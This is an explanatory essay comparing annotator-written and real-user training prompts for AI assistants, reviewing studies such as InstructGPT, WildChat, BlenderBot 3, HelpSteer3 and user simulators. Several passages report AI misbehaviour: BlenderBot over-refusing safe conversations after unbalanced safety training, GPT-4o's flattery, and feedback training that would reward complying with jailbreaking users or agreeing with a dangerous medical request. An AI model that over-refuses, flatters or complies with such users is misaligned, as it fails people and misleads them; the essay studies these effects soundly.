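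Even if nothing transfers, copying q exactly may not be the best use of a budget. Suppose that the avoidable part of the error for each kind of request falls with the square root of the number of examples, at the same rate for all kinds. The share of data that minimises error in use is then

p(c) ∝ q(c)^(2/3)

For the three kinds of request above, the best shares would be about 24.5% short questions, 51% writing and 24.5% role-play, compared with 20%, 60% and 20% in use. After thousands of writing prompts, one more teaches the model less than another role-play prompt would. This calculation supports collecting a larger share of the rarer requests than occurs in use, but it doesn't justify a collection with only 5% role-play.

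### What happened when researchers changed the training data

The best test would compare two assistants that differed only in whether annotators or users wrote their training prompts. But each of the experiments below also changed the answers, the training method or the kind of conversation.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections that turn standard language-processing tasks into instructions. They used about a million examples from each. Contractors then compared the models' answers with those of a baseline that had learned only from demonstrations, using prompts from customers whose data had not been in training:

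| Model | How often contractors preferred it to the baseline |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 26.8% |

Ouyang and colleagues attribute part of the difference between InstructGPT and the FLAN and T0 models to the tasks in their training data. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. But InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning, and the FLAN and T0 models were not.

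Comparing the baseline with the FLAN and T0 models is fairer, because all three learned only from examples. Annotators had written 89% of the baseline's roughly 13,000 training prompts. Contractors preferred it to the FLAN and T0 models about seven times in ten, so those prompts prepared a model for customers better than a million examples of public tasks did. But the contractors had also written the baseline's example answers, so some of its advantage may come from those answers rather than the prompts.

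Zhao and colleagues went the other way and trained on real users' prompts. In their 2024 WildChat paper, they fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on conversations collected up to July 2023 and named it WildLlama. GPT-4 graded its answers on MT-bench, a test with two-turn conversations:

| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildLlama | 6.80 | 5.90 | 6.35 |
| Llama-2 Chat | 6.41 | 6.12 | 6.26 |

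WildLlama was trained on real users' prompts and Meta's Llama-2 Chat on annotators' prompts, but the models also differed in how they learned to answer. WildLlama learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Llama-2 Chat learned from human demonstrations and preference comparisons. A difference in the quality of the answers could easily account for WildLlama's 0.09-point lead. WildLlama also did worse when GPT-4 compared the two models' answers directly, possibly because it had no reinforcement learning.

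### Game players and crowd workers

In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) compared paid and unpaid people more directly. They built a free role-playing game in which a player and a model spoke as characters in a medieval fantasy world. The game attracted more than 13,000 players. An earlier project had paid 1,052 crowd workers to hold conversations in the same world.

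The researchers trained models to pick a character's actual next message from 20 candidates, and tested them on the players' dialogue:

| Training data | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers' dialogue | 80.63% |
| The same amount of players' dialogue | 83.59% |
| All the players' dialogue | 85.95% |
| Both sources together | 87.2% |

With equal amounts of data, players' dialogue gave an advantage of about three points over crowd workers' dialogue. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as the crowd workers and "u" 28 times as often, while the crowd workers wrote more about crops and villagers. The crowd workers' dialogue was still useful, since combining the two gave the best results.

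Both groups were acting assigned characters, one for fun and the other for money, so the experiment doesn't compare people who need an answer with people who invent a question. The crowd workers had also talked to one another, while the players, like those in the test, talked to a model. This difference in partner may explain some of the three points.

A model trained only on crowd workers' dialogue scored 87.12% accuracy on new conversations from crowd workers and 81.61% on conversations from players. Its accuracy also fell to 82.43% on crowd workers' conversations set in places missing from its training data. A change of setting could therefore reduce accuracy almost as much as a change of speaker.

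Shuster and colleagues then tested models in the live game. Adding players' dialogue to the training data increased the share of players who went on to another round by 1.3 percentage points, with a margin of 0.7. The added dialogue also made the training set larger, which could account for part of the increase.

The game also showed that paid judges can miss something that matters to players. Crowd workers gave a larger model and a smaller one almost the same overall rating, 3.69 and 3.67. Yet the share of players who continued was 3.2 points lower with the larger model, averaged over the game's different versions. The workers, who unlike players had to finish boring conversations, marked more of the larger model's messages as repetitive or boring, but this hardly affected their overall ratings.

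### BlenderBot meets the public

Meta's BlenderBot 3 provides the closest comparison between the paid workers whose data trained a chatbot and the public who later used it. Meta fine-tuned the model on crowd-sourced data and opened it to adults in the United States in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues then used the resulting conversations to improve it (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023).

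BlenderBot 3 had a separate safety classifier, a program that checked its messages for unsafe content. The researchers had trained the classifier on four older datasets, three of them from crowd workers. On messages from the public site, its F1 score, which falls if the classifier misses unsafe messages or flags safe ones, was 51.42 out of 100. After training on annotated messages from the site, an updated version scored 98.44.

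The first score exaggerates the effect of the change in users. The old classifier had been screening messages on the live site, so any unsafe messages that got through were ones it had already missed, and it was bound to score poorly on them. After the update, three of the four scores on the older datasets hardly changed, but the fourth, on adversarial messages from crowd workers, fell from 86.21 to 78.71. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe performance on the older datasets as unaffected.

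In another experiment, the researchers trained a smaller BlenderBot further on public dialogue datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used a reward model to estimate the share of good replies to prompts from the public site. That share went from 83.3% to 82.9%, and they suspected the added data was too unlike what people wrote on the site. The result shows that adding dialogue written by annotators doesn't always help with real users, but the experiment didn't compare equal amounts of dialogue from annotators and users.

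Using the public conversations did help. Crowd workers rated 94.4% of the final full-size model's replies as good, up from 85.3% for the original. But the researchers also used a different training method and new labels, many from paid workers, to separate good replies from bad. The smaller model had become worse when they added all of the users' own messages to its training without such labels.

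Early users were not a stable standard either. After the launch, many people tried to provoke the chatbot or asked about Facebook and its chief executive. A small group recruited through advertisements before the press coverage had done so much less often. Training prompts matched to one group would therefore have misrepresented the other.

### A role-playing model and a learned user

In the most recent experiment, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of the same small assistant through conversations with simulated users, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user with a particular goal. Another was the same model after further training on users' messages from WildChat. Two language models scored the conversations for reinforcement learning.

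The researchers then recruited 283 people through Prolific and assigned each a type of writing (a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement). Participants picked a purpose from a list, such as writing a blog post about taking up a language as an adult, and answered questions about things like their intended audience. They then held a conversation of at least five turns. At each turn they chose between answers from two unnamed assistants, and the conversation continued from the answer they chose.

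| Comparison | How often people preferred the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing model, against the starting assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the learned user, against the starting assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the learned user, against trained with the role-playing model | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training the assistant with the role-playing model produced no detectable improvement for people, while training it with the learned user produced a moderate one. People often described the assistant trained with the learned user as more personal and attentive to context, though some found its answers too long when they wanted something brief. They found the assistant trained with the role-playing model thorough, but often stiff and full of bullet points.

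A developer who tested the assistants only with the role-playing model would have missed the difference. Suh and colleagues scored each assistant out of 100 with each simulator. They also tested the assistants on WildBench, which contains 1,024 conversations held back from WildChat:

| Training partner | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the learned user | Wins against the starting assistant on WildBench |
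|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | — |
| Role-playing model | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% |
| Role-playing model after a real opening message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9% |
| Learned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% |

Two assistants, one trained with the role-playing model and the other with the learned user, scored only 0.2 points apart when the role-playing model was the user, but 9.6 points apart when the learned user was. Tests on held-back annotator data can hide differences between assistants in the same way.

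WildBench favours the learned user to some extent, because both come from WildChat. The study with people is better evidence here, since its participants had no connection with WildChat. But they were paid and chose their purposes from a list, so they were more like annotators than like people who open a chatbot because they need a personal statement.

The users in training were language models, so the study doesn't measure how annotators affect an assistant. Prompted models tend to play cooperative users who write well-organised messages. OpenAssistant's volunteers were also told to write cleanly, but people can lose patience or misread an answer, which role-playing models rarely do. Annotators may therefore be better training partners than the role-playing model was.

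### Which faults can be traced to the mismatch?

People could blame almost any fault in an assistant on its annotators. Here, that link counts as shown only if an experiment changed the user's side of the training conversations and the fault changed too. Effects shown with simulated users are only plausible for annotators.

Annotators' prompts plausibly leave an assistant worse at handling vague requests. Zhao and colleagues observed that WildChat users often didn't spell out what they wanted. One wrote only "make a ceer model paragraph". An annotator who invents a task has already decided what it is, so the prompt is more likely to state it. Vague prompts from real users can also be dropped before training. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. In the 2026 study, the learned user's messages were more ambiguous and left out more information than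 the role-playing model's. Training with the learned user helped, but the researchers did not isolate the effect of vagueness.

These experiments did not test how the mismatch affects long requests. WildLlama was relatively weak at extracting information from text, even though WildChat's long prompts gave it plenty of pasted text to learn from, so longer training prompts may not solve the problem. InstructGPT did worse when a prompt contained several conditions, but its annotators had written long prompts, so short training prompts probably don't explain the result.

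Suh and colleagues compared assistants trained with different simulated users. On WildBench's role-play tasks, the assistant trained with the learned user met 11.8 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the role-playing model. The gain was 12.9 points for creative writing, and there was no significant difference for mathematics or coding. The researchers suggest that open-ended tasks depend more on adapting to the user, whereas a mathematics problem has the same right answer for everyone. It is plausible that annotators' prompts cause a similar weakness in role-play, but this study did not test that. The 40% error rate in the opening example is invented.

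None of these experiments tested how an assistant responds to someone in distress. Suh and colleagues chose writing tasks partly to avoid collecting private information, which also excluded many conversations in which distress might arise. Training on dialogues in which annotators act out grief may improve a model's responses to grieving people, or may fit the model to neater explanations than grieving people give. Anthropic's early models recommended therapy too readily, but the researchers did not compare acted and real distress.

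Over-refusal, in which an assistant turns down harmless requests, can result from a lack of harmless examples in training. Xu and colleagues took conversations in which BlenderBot had said something unsafe, replaced the unsafe reply with a fixed suggestion to change the subject, and trained the model on the result. The model began to give that reply in safe conversations too, and its estimated share of good replies fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. Varying the wording of the suggestion raised the share to 87.7%. When the researchers also trained the model not to change the subject in safe conversations, the share returned to 90.4%, and the model remained almost entirely safe.

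The unsafe conversations came from the public, so the experiment shows how an unbalanced collection causes over-refusal but doesn't show that annotators are responsible. Annotators could plausibly create the same imbalance, for instance by using curse words only when red-teaming.

The evidence on later turns is mixed. Suh and colleagues compared two assistants, one trained with the learned user and the other with a role-playing partner that started from a real user's opening message. When they tested both with the learned user, the gap between them grew as conversations got longer. Both had practised on real openings, so the difference probably came from the simulated follow-ups. With real people, the advantage of training with the learned user also tended to grow at later turns, but there were too few comparisons at each turn to be sure. The set-up may have hidden some of the difference.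 Each conversation continued from the better answer, so an assistant didn't always have to build on its own mistakes.

WildLlama's results suggest the opposite. Its MT-bench score fell by 0.90 points between the first and second turns, while the score of Llama-2 Chat, which was trained on annotators' conversations averaging almost four turns, fell by only 0.29.

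## Can the played user be improved or replaced?

The smallest change is to keep the annotators and give them different work. In the previous section's invented example, writing makes up 60% of what users ask for but only 25% of what annotators supply. The developer could set a quota for each kind of request and stop accepting short questions once it had enough.

### Different work for annotators

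A quota controls how many requests of each kind arrive, but not what they are like. For a request x of kind c,

p(x) = p(c) · p(x | c)

and the quota sets only p(c). An annotator who owes twenty writing requests can send twenty birthday poems. The developer could ask for five drafts to shorten and five awkward emails to relatives instead, but it would then have to know in more detail what its users write.

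Hourly pay makes annotators less tempted to fill their quota with whatever is quickest to write. Filtering out duplicates removes some of the remaining repetition. Because a filter for exact copies misses reused templates, the developer has to compare prompts by meaning and drop any whose embedding is very close to one already kept. But a strict filter also removes requests that are common among real users, thousands of whom want nearly the same cover letter. It would be safer to drop near-copies from a single annotator and keep those that different people wrote independently.

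Embeddings can also show how varied a collection is. In their 2025 work on WildChat at Meta, Jin and colleagues took 500 requests from each of three collections and calculated the average cosine distance between pairs. Anthropic's annotator-authored dialogues scored 0.751. HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset that drew on prompts from ChatGPT users, scored 0.848, and their own WildChat data scored 0.865. A developer could track this figure while revising its brief, but a high score means only that the prompts differ from one another, so a collection of gibberish might also score well.

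Spreading the work over more annotators probably helps. Jin and colleagues trained one model on conversations from 1,268 WildChat users and another on the same amount of data from 10 heavy users, and the first model was better. These were real users rather than annotators, but ten annotators would have a similarly narrow range of habits.

A developer could also ask annotators to bring tasks they actually need to do that day, much as the participants in *ThoughtTrace* chose their own. The annotators would then care about the answers, but each would have a limited number of tasks to bring. If each annotator brought two a week, Anthropic's group of 30 would need more than nine years to produce the roughly 29,500 conversations in its helpfulness data. A thousand annotators could do it in about 15 weeks, but the developer would have to recruit and train them, and the conversations would contain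 real private details.

### Reweighting what annotators have written

A developer that has already collected its data can change how much each comparison counts in training. The weight for requests of kind c is

w(c) = q(c) / p(c)

and training multiplies each comparison's loss by its weight. Since p(c) · w(c) = q(c), each kind of request then counts in proportion to its share of use. With 10,000 comparisons and the earlier shares, the weights are:

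| Kind of request | Share of data, p | Share of use, q | Comparisons | Weight | Comparisons × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 70% | 20% | 7,000 | 0.29 | 2,000 |
| Writing | 25% | 60% | 2,500 | 2.4 | 6,000 |
| Role-play | 5% | 20% | 500 | 4 | 2,000 |

The weighted comparisons still add up to 10,000, but a fifth of the total now depends on only 500 of them. Statisticians estimate the loss of precision with the effective sample size, in which both sums run over all the comparisons:

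n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The squared weights sum to about 22,970, so n_eff = 10,000² / 22,970, or about 4,350. If comparisons of every kind are equally noisy, the weighted data give an average about as precise as 4,350 comparisons collected in the right proportions would. Discarding the surplus instead would be worse, leaving only 2,500 comparisons, because the 500 role-play comparisons would have to make up a fifth of the total.

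Reweighting also magnifies mistakes. A careless choice between two role-play answers counts 14 times as much as one between two answers to a short question.

Weights cannot supply missing request types, such as role-play if annotators never asked for it. They also cannot add variety within a type. If all the role-play involves pirates, a weight of four makes those dialogues count four times as much but adds no other characters.

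Reweighting takes almost no computation, but the developer has to know q. A company can estimate q from its own traffic. An outsider who used WildChat's shares would be fitting the model to that site's unusual users.

### Real prompts with paid judges

A developer can have annotators judge answers to real requests instead of inventing requests themselves. Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia did this in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), using prompts from WildChat and ShareGPT. They sampled the WildChat prompts by topic and complexity, and the ShareGPT prompts by language, roughly in proportion to how common each language was in that collection.

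For each prompt, two of 17 models each wrote an answer. Three to five people independently compared the answers on a six-point scale, which ran from the first being much better to the second being much better, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use a chatbot. Judges of science questions needed a relevant degree, and judges of code needed software engineering experience. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and the final dataset has 40,476 comparisons.

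Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of the data and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The highest scores, 85.5% and 78.6%, came from models that wrote a critique before each score, with 32 scores averaged. Among conventional reward models, which output only a score, the best results were 82.4% and 73.7%, from two different models. The same starting model reached 77.3% and 68.6% when trained conventionally on the older HelpSteer2 data. But the new dataset is more than four times as large, and HelpSteer2 also drew on real users' prompts, so the gain doesn't show how much real prompts contribute.

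The researchers then used a reward model trained on the English comparisons to train an assistant, whose WildBench score rose from 52.5 to 60.0. An earlier Nvidia reward model had already raised the score to 58.9, so the new data accounted for only a small part of the improvement.

The main drawback of this method is that the judges don't know what the user wanted. Suppose a woman pastes in an email to her brother about their father's care home and asks for a softer version. One answer apologises and the other just removes the accusations. She would know at once which she could send, but a judge would have to guess who was at fault in the quarrel. An annotator who had invented the email would at least know what they meant by "softer".

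The rules for cleaning the data may remove many requests that leave out something only their author knows, which users often make. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed best for each prompt, then dropped the prompt if even those differed by more than two points on the scale. They took large disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that the judges had missed something, but judges may also disagree because the request lacks information. They reported agreement between judges of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but calculated it after this filtering, which makes the task look easier than it was.

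Later user messages may also no longer fit the conversation. To avoid using text written by ChatGPT, the researchers replaced the assistant's earlier answers with new ones from other models, and the judges saw only the replacements. A user message such as "no, I meant the second one" might then refer to something that isn't in the new answer.

### Learning from what users say next

Real users also comment on answers, so a developer can try to learn from their reactions without paying a judge. Jin and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with WildChat. In the first, they looked for messages in which a user asked again and gave feedback, such as a request for more detail. They had a Llama model rewrite its earlier answer to take the feedback into account, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original.

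The second method also works when the user never replies. A model summarised each user's preferences from their past conversations, for example that they liked statistics. The assistant wrote 64 answers to a prompt, and a reward model given the summary scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference comparison.

They then had another model, OpenAI's o3, decide whether a WildChat user would prefer the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones:

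| Training | Answers preferred to ChatGPT's |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites that used the feedback | 52.0% |
| Rewards that ignored the user's preferences | 47.9% |
| Rewards that used the user's preferences | 51.3% |

Much of the gain came without personal information or feedback, but the users' words added nearly six points to the value of the rewrites. Ten people also judged 50 answers each and preferred the two trained models to the starting one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. None of the human or machine judges had written the original requests.

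The method also depended heavily on removing bad examples. Filtering the rewrites with a reward model raised the gain on the main test from 2.5 points to 23.4. The developer therefore could not rely on users' reactions alone and needed a separate way to judge which ones to learn from.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got less encouraging results. They looked for messages in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a user rephrased a request, pointed out an error, or asked for something missing. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in most of the conversations, wrote improved answers. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate them. The table shows their scores after training on WildChat conversations:

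| Answers used in training | Vicuna, MT-bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew negative feedback | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten to address that feedback | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback gave the best scores on MT-bench, which has short questions that people wrote for the test. On WildBench's longer, real requests, it scored lower than ignoring the feedback, and Vicuna did worse than before training. A simpler method, which encouraged answers that users had praised and discouraged those they had criticised, also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score, to 24.3 with WildChat conversations and 21.3 with LMSYS-Chat-1M.

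One explanation Liu and colleagues suggest is that the rewrites taught the models to guess at wishes nobody had expressed. Suppose a user asks how tides work, gets a good answer, and then says the explanation is for a six-year-old. The rewritten answer is for a six-year-old, but the prompt paired with it in training only asks how tides work. A model trained on many such pairs may follow clear instructions less closely.

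The feedback labels were also unreliable. In 109 conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

The two teams' results may be compatible. Jin and colleagues filtered the rewrites and trained the model to tell better answers from worse ones, while Liu and colleagues trained their models to copy the rewrites. In the Meta study, copying also worked less well than learning from comparisons. The teams used different models and tests too, so the results don't show which difference mattered most.

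Liu and colleagues found that prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these prompts came from users trying to get around a model's safety rules, who praised the model to encourage further harmful answers. Rewarding those answers would teach the model to comply with such users.

An assistant that learns to please its users may also flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI published a post about flattery in GPT-4o, which was already deployed. Flattery does not have to come from users' ratings, since annotators may also favour answers that agree with them.

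### Failures that users don't report

Even a perfect system for finding complaints would miss wrong answers that users didn't complain about. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It labeled about 63% of them as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no clear sign of a problem. The user might have accepted a confident false answer or left the conversation.

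In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain about the answer. In the longer conversations, the share of failures with no clear sign fell to 50%. This is a better guide to how often people don't object when they have the chance, but it still means half of the failures would provide no feedback to train on.

Models made all of these judgements. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the labels, but they could agree and still be wrong about what a user wanted. They also worked from short summaries of each conversation rather than the conversation itself, because this made them agree more often.

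Potts and Sudhof reran 2,000 of the study's single-message prompts on newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop is informative, but the finding about invisibility was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers.

### How closely do simulated users behave like real ones?

A user simulator can reply to any answer at any hour, for a small fraction of an annotator's cost. Two studies from May 2026 measured how closely simulators' behaviour matches people's.

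*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with WildChat users. For 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, the researchers summarised the user's goal and gave it to the simulator, which then talked to an assistant. A language model described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. The researchers turned these descriptions into embeddings and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

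If R_i is the share of real users in cluster i, S_i is the share of simulated users, and M_i is the average of the two, the gap is

JS = ½ Σ_i R_i log(R_i / M_i) + ½ Σ_i S_i log(S_i / M_i)

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the shares match exactly. Suppose there were only two clusters, curt and chatty. If 80% of real users were curt but 80% of simulated ones were chatty, the divergence would be 0.19 using natural logarithms. With no overlap, it would be 0.69.

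As a baseline, the researchers compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals. Some of the results were:

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on users' messages | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

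Even the best simulator's gap was about nine times the baseline for coding and twenty times for writing. UserLM-8b, a small model, did best on writing, but the test favoured it because it was trained on WildChat. On coding tasks, Gemini rarely reproduced the terse, businesslike messages of real users, and it added greetings and thanks that real users seldom wrote.

Part of the gap may come from the assistants. WildChat's users talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, while the simulators talked to a much newer Qwen model that probably needed less correction. The baseline doesn't account for this, because both groups of real users came from WildChat.

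Mehri and colleagues also tried picking one of two simulators at random for each conversation. Mixing Gemini and GPT-5.4 reduced the coding gap to 0.226, and mixing Gemini and UserLM-8b reduced the writing gap to 0.401. Mixing two simulators with similar habits did not help.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) measured specific habits instead of clusters. They selected about 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which people spent at least four turns on one task, then gave the same tasks to seven simulators. They compared eight features, including message length, spelling and grammar mistakes, feedback, and how much users revealed about themselves.

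| User | Words written per conversation | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 7.0 |
| UserLM | 90 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3, told to be a human user | 309 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2, told to be a human user | 659 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.2, given a persona to suit the task | 2,102 | 7.0 |

Most of the simulators were wordier than real users, gave more praise and offered more background, which made the assistant's job easier. UserLM was too brief, partly because the researchers followed its developers' advice and rejected any message longer than 25 words.

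Liu and colleagues tested three models as user simulators both with and without tailored personas, such as an adult who has just learned they have diabetes. The personas made all three less realistic in what they revealed about themselves. A model may treat every detail of its persona as something it has to mention. Human annotators with assigned personas might do the same, but this study did not include any.

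The simplest response to these gaps is to train simulators on better data. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua tried this with messages written by a model. They trained one simulator on 10,000 synthetic replies to Reddit posts and another on about 10,000 real ones, rewarding each for writing a reply close to the one in its data. The reward rose steadily with the synthetic replies but barely moved with the real ones. A developer who saw only the first result would have thought the method worked. People don't reply to Reddit posts the way they write to an assistant, so the difference between the two results may be larger or smaller for assistant dialogues.

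### What MIMESIS adds

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) tested whether simulated users make tasks as hard as real users do. It used τ-bench, in which an AI agent helps customers while following a company's rules. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users, but 82.4–84.4% of the time when leading commercial models played the customer. A developer who relied on those models would have overestimated the agent's success rate by about 20 points.

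Small Qwen models without special training were too difficult as simulated users, reducing the agent's success rate by about 15 or 16 points. With simulators built to play users, the agent's success rate came within 10.3 points of its rate with real users.

MIMESIS is a simulator whose larger version has 9 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it to predict what a person would write next in a conversation with an assistant. They then trained it on the private notes of *ThoughtTrace* participants to produce a private thought before each message. If an answer about flights ignores the customer's budget, the simulator can generate the thought that the flights are too expensive but write only "anything else?".

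In the last stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the simulator for 13 awkward habits they had identified in *ThoughtTrace*. These included withholding a requirement, gradually changing the goal, and not answering the assistant's questions properly. This training used customer-service conversations, in which the simulator had to stay consistent with the customer's records.

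Phan and colleagues then trained agents in eight environments. Agents that had practised with MIMESIS did better than agents that had practised with GPT-5.5, whichever of nine unfamiliar simulators played the user, so they had learned something that wasn't specific to MIMESIS. But the nine test users were simulators too, and simulators often share habits that people lack. The study with 283 people in the previous section is more direct evidence that training with a more realistic simulator can help real users, though it tested a different simulator.

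### What annotators can still do

Some of these replacements still rely on paid people. HelpSteer3-Preference needed thousands of judges, and MIMESIS learned to generate private thoughts using data from participants recruited through Prolific.

Using annotators also simplifies consent, because they know before they type anything that a developer will keep it. WildChat's users agreed to publication too, but one of them pasted in the details of immigration clients who had not. A tenant invented by an annotator has no bank account or passport number to leak. Annotators who bring their own tasks lose much of this advantage, since a real tenancy agreement names the landlord as well, who may not have agreed.

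Some requests are too rare to collect by waiting for users to make them. If one conversation in 100,000 involved a particular medical emergency, a random sample of 40,000 would have about a 67% chance of containing none, but a developer can ask annotators to write fifty. Dangerous requests do occur in logs, but Wang and colleagues removed unsafe prompts from their data, which is reasonable when publishing a dataset. An assistant trained only on the remaining data would get little practice in handling such prompts. Red-teamers can supply the missing examples under controlled conditions, although they may not ask as a person with a harmful purpose would.

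Experts can write and judge tasks that few users could check. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, even though they had the strongest models. An expert can also recognise a bad answer that a user would like. For example, a user who feels well might ask whether they can stop taking their blood-pressure tablets, and thank the assistant for saying yes. Training on users' reactions would reward that answer, but a pharmacist would mark it as a dangerous mistake. The developer has to pay for an expert and give them time to use their knowledge.
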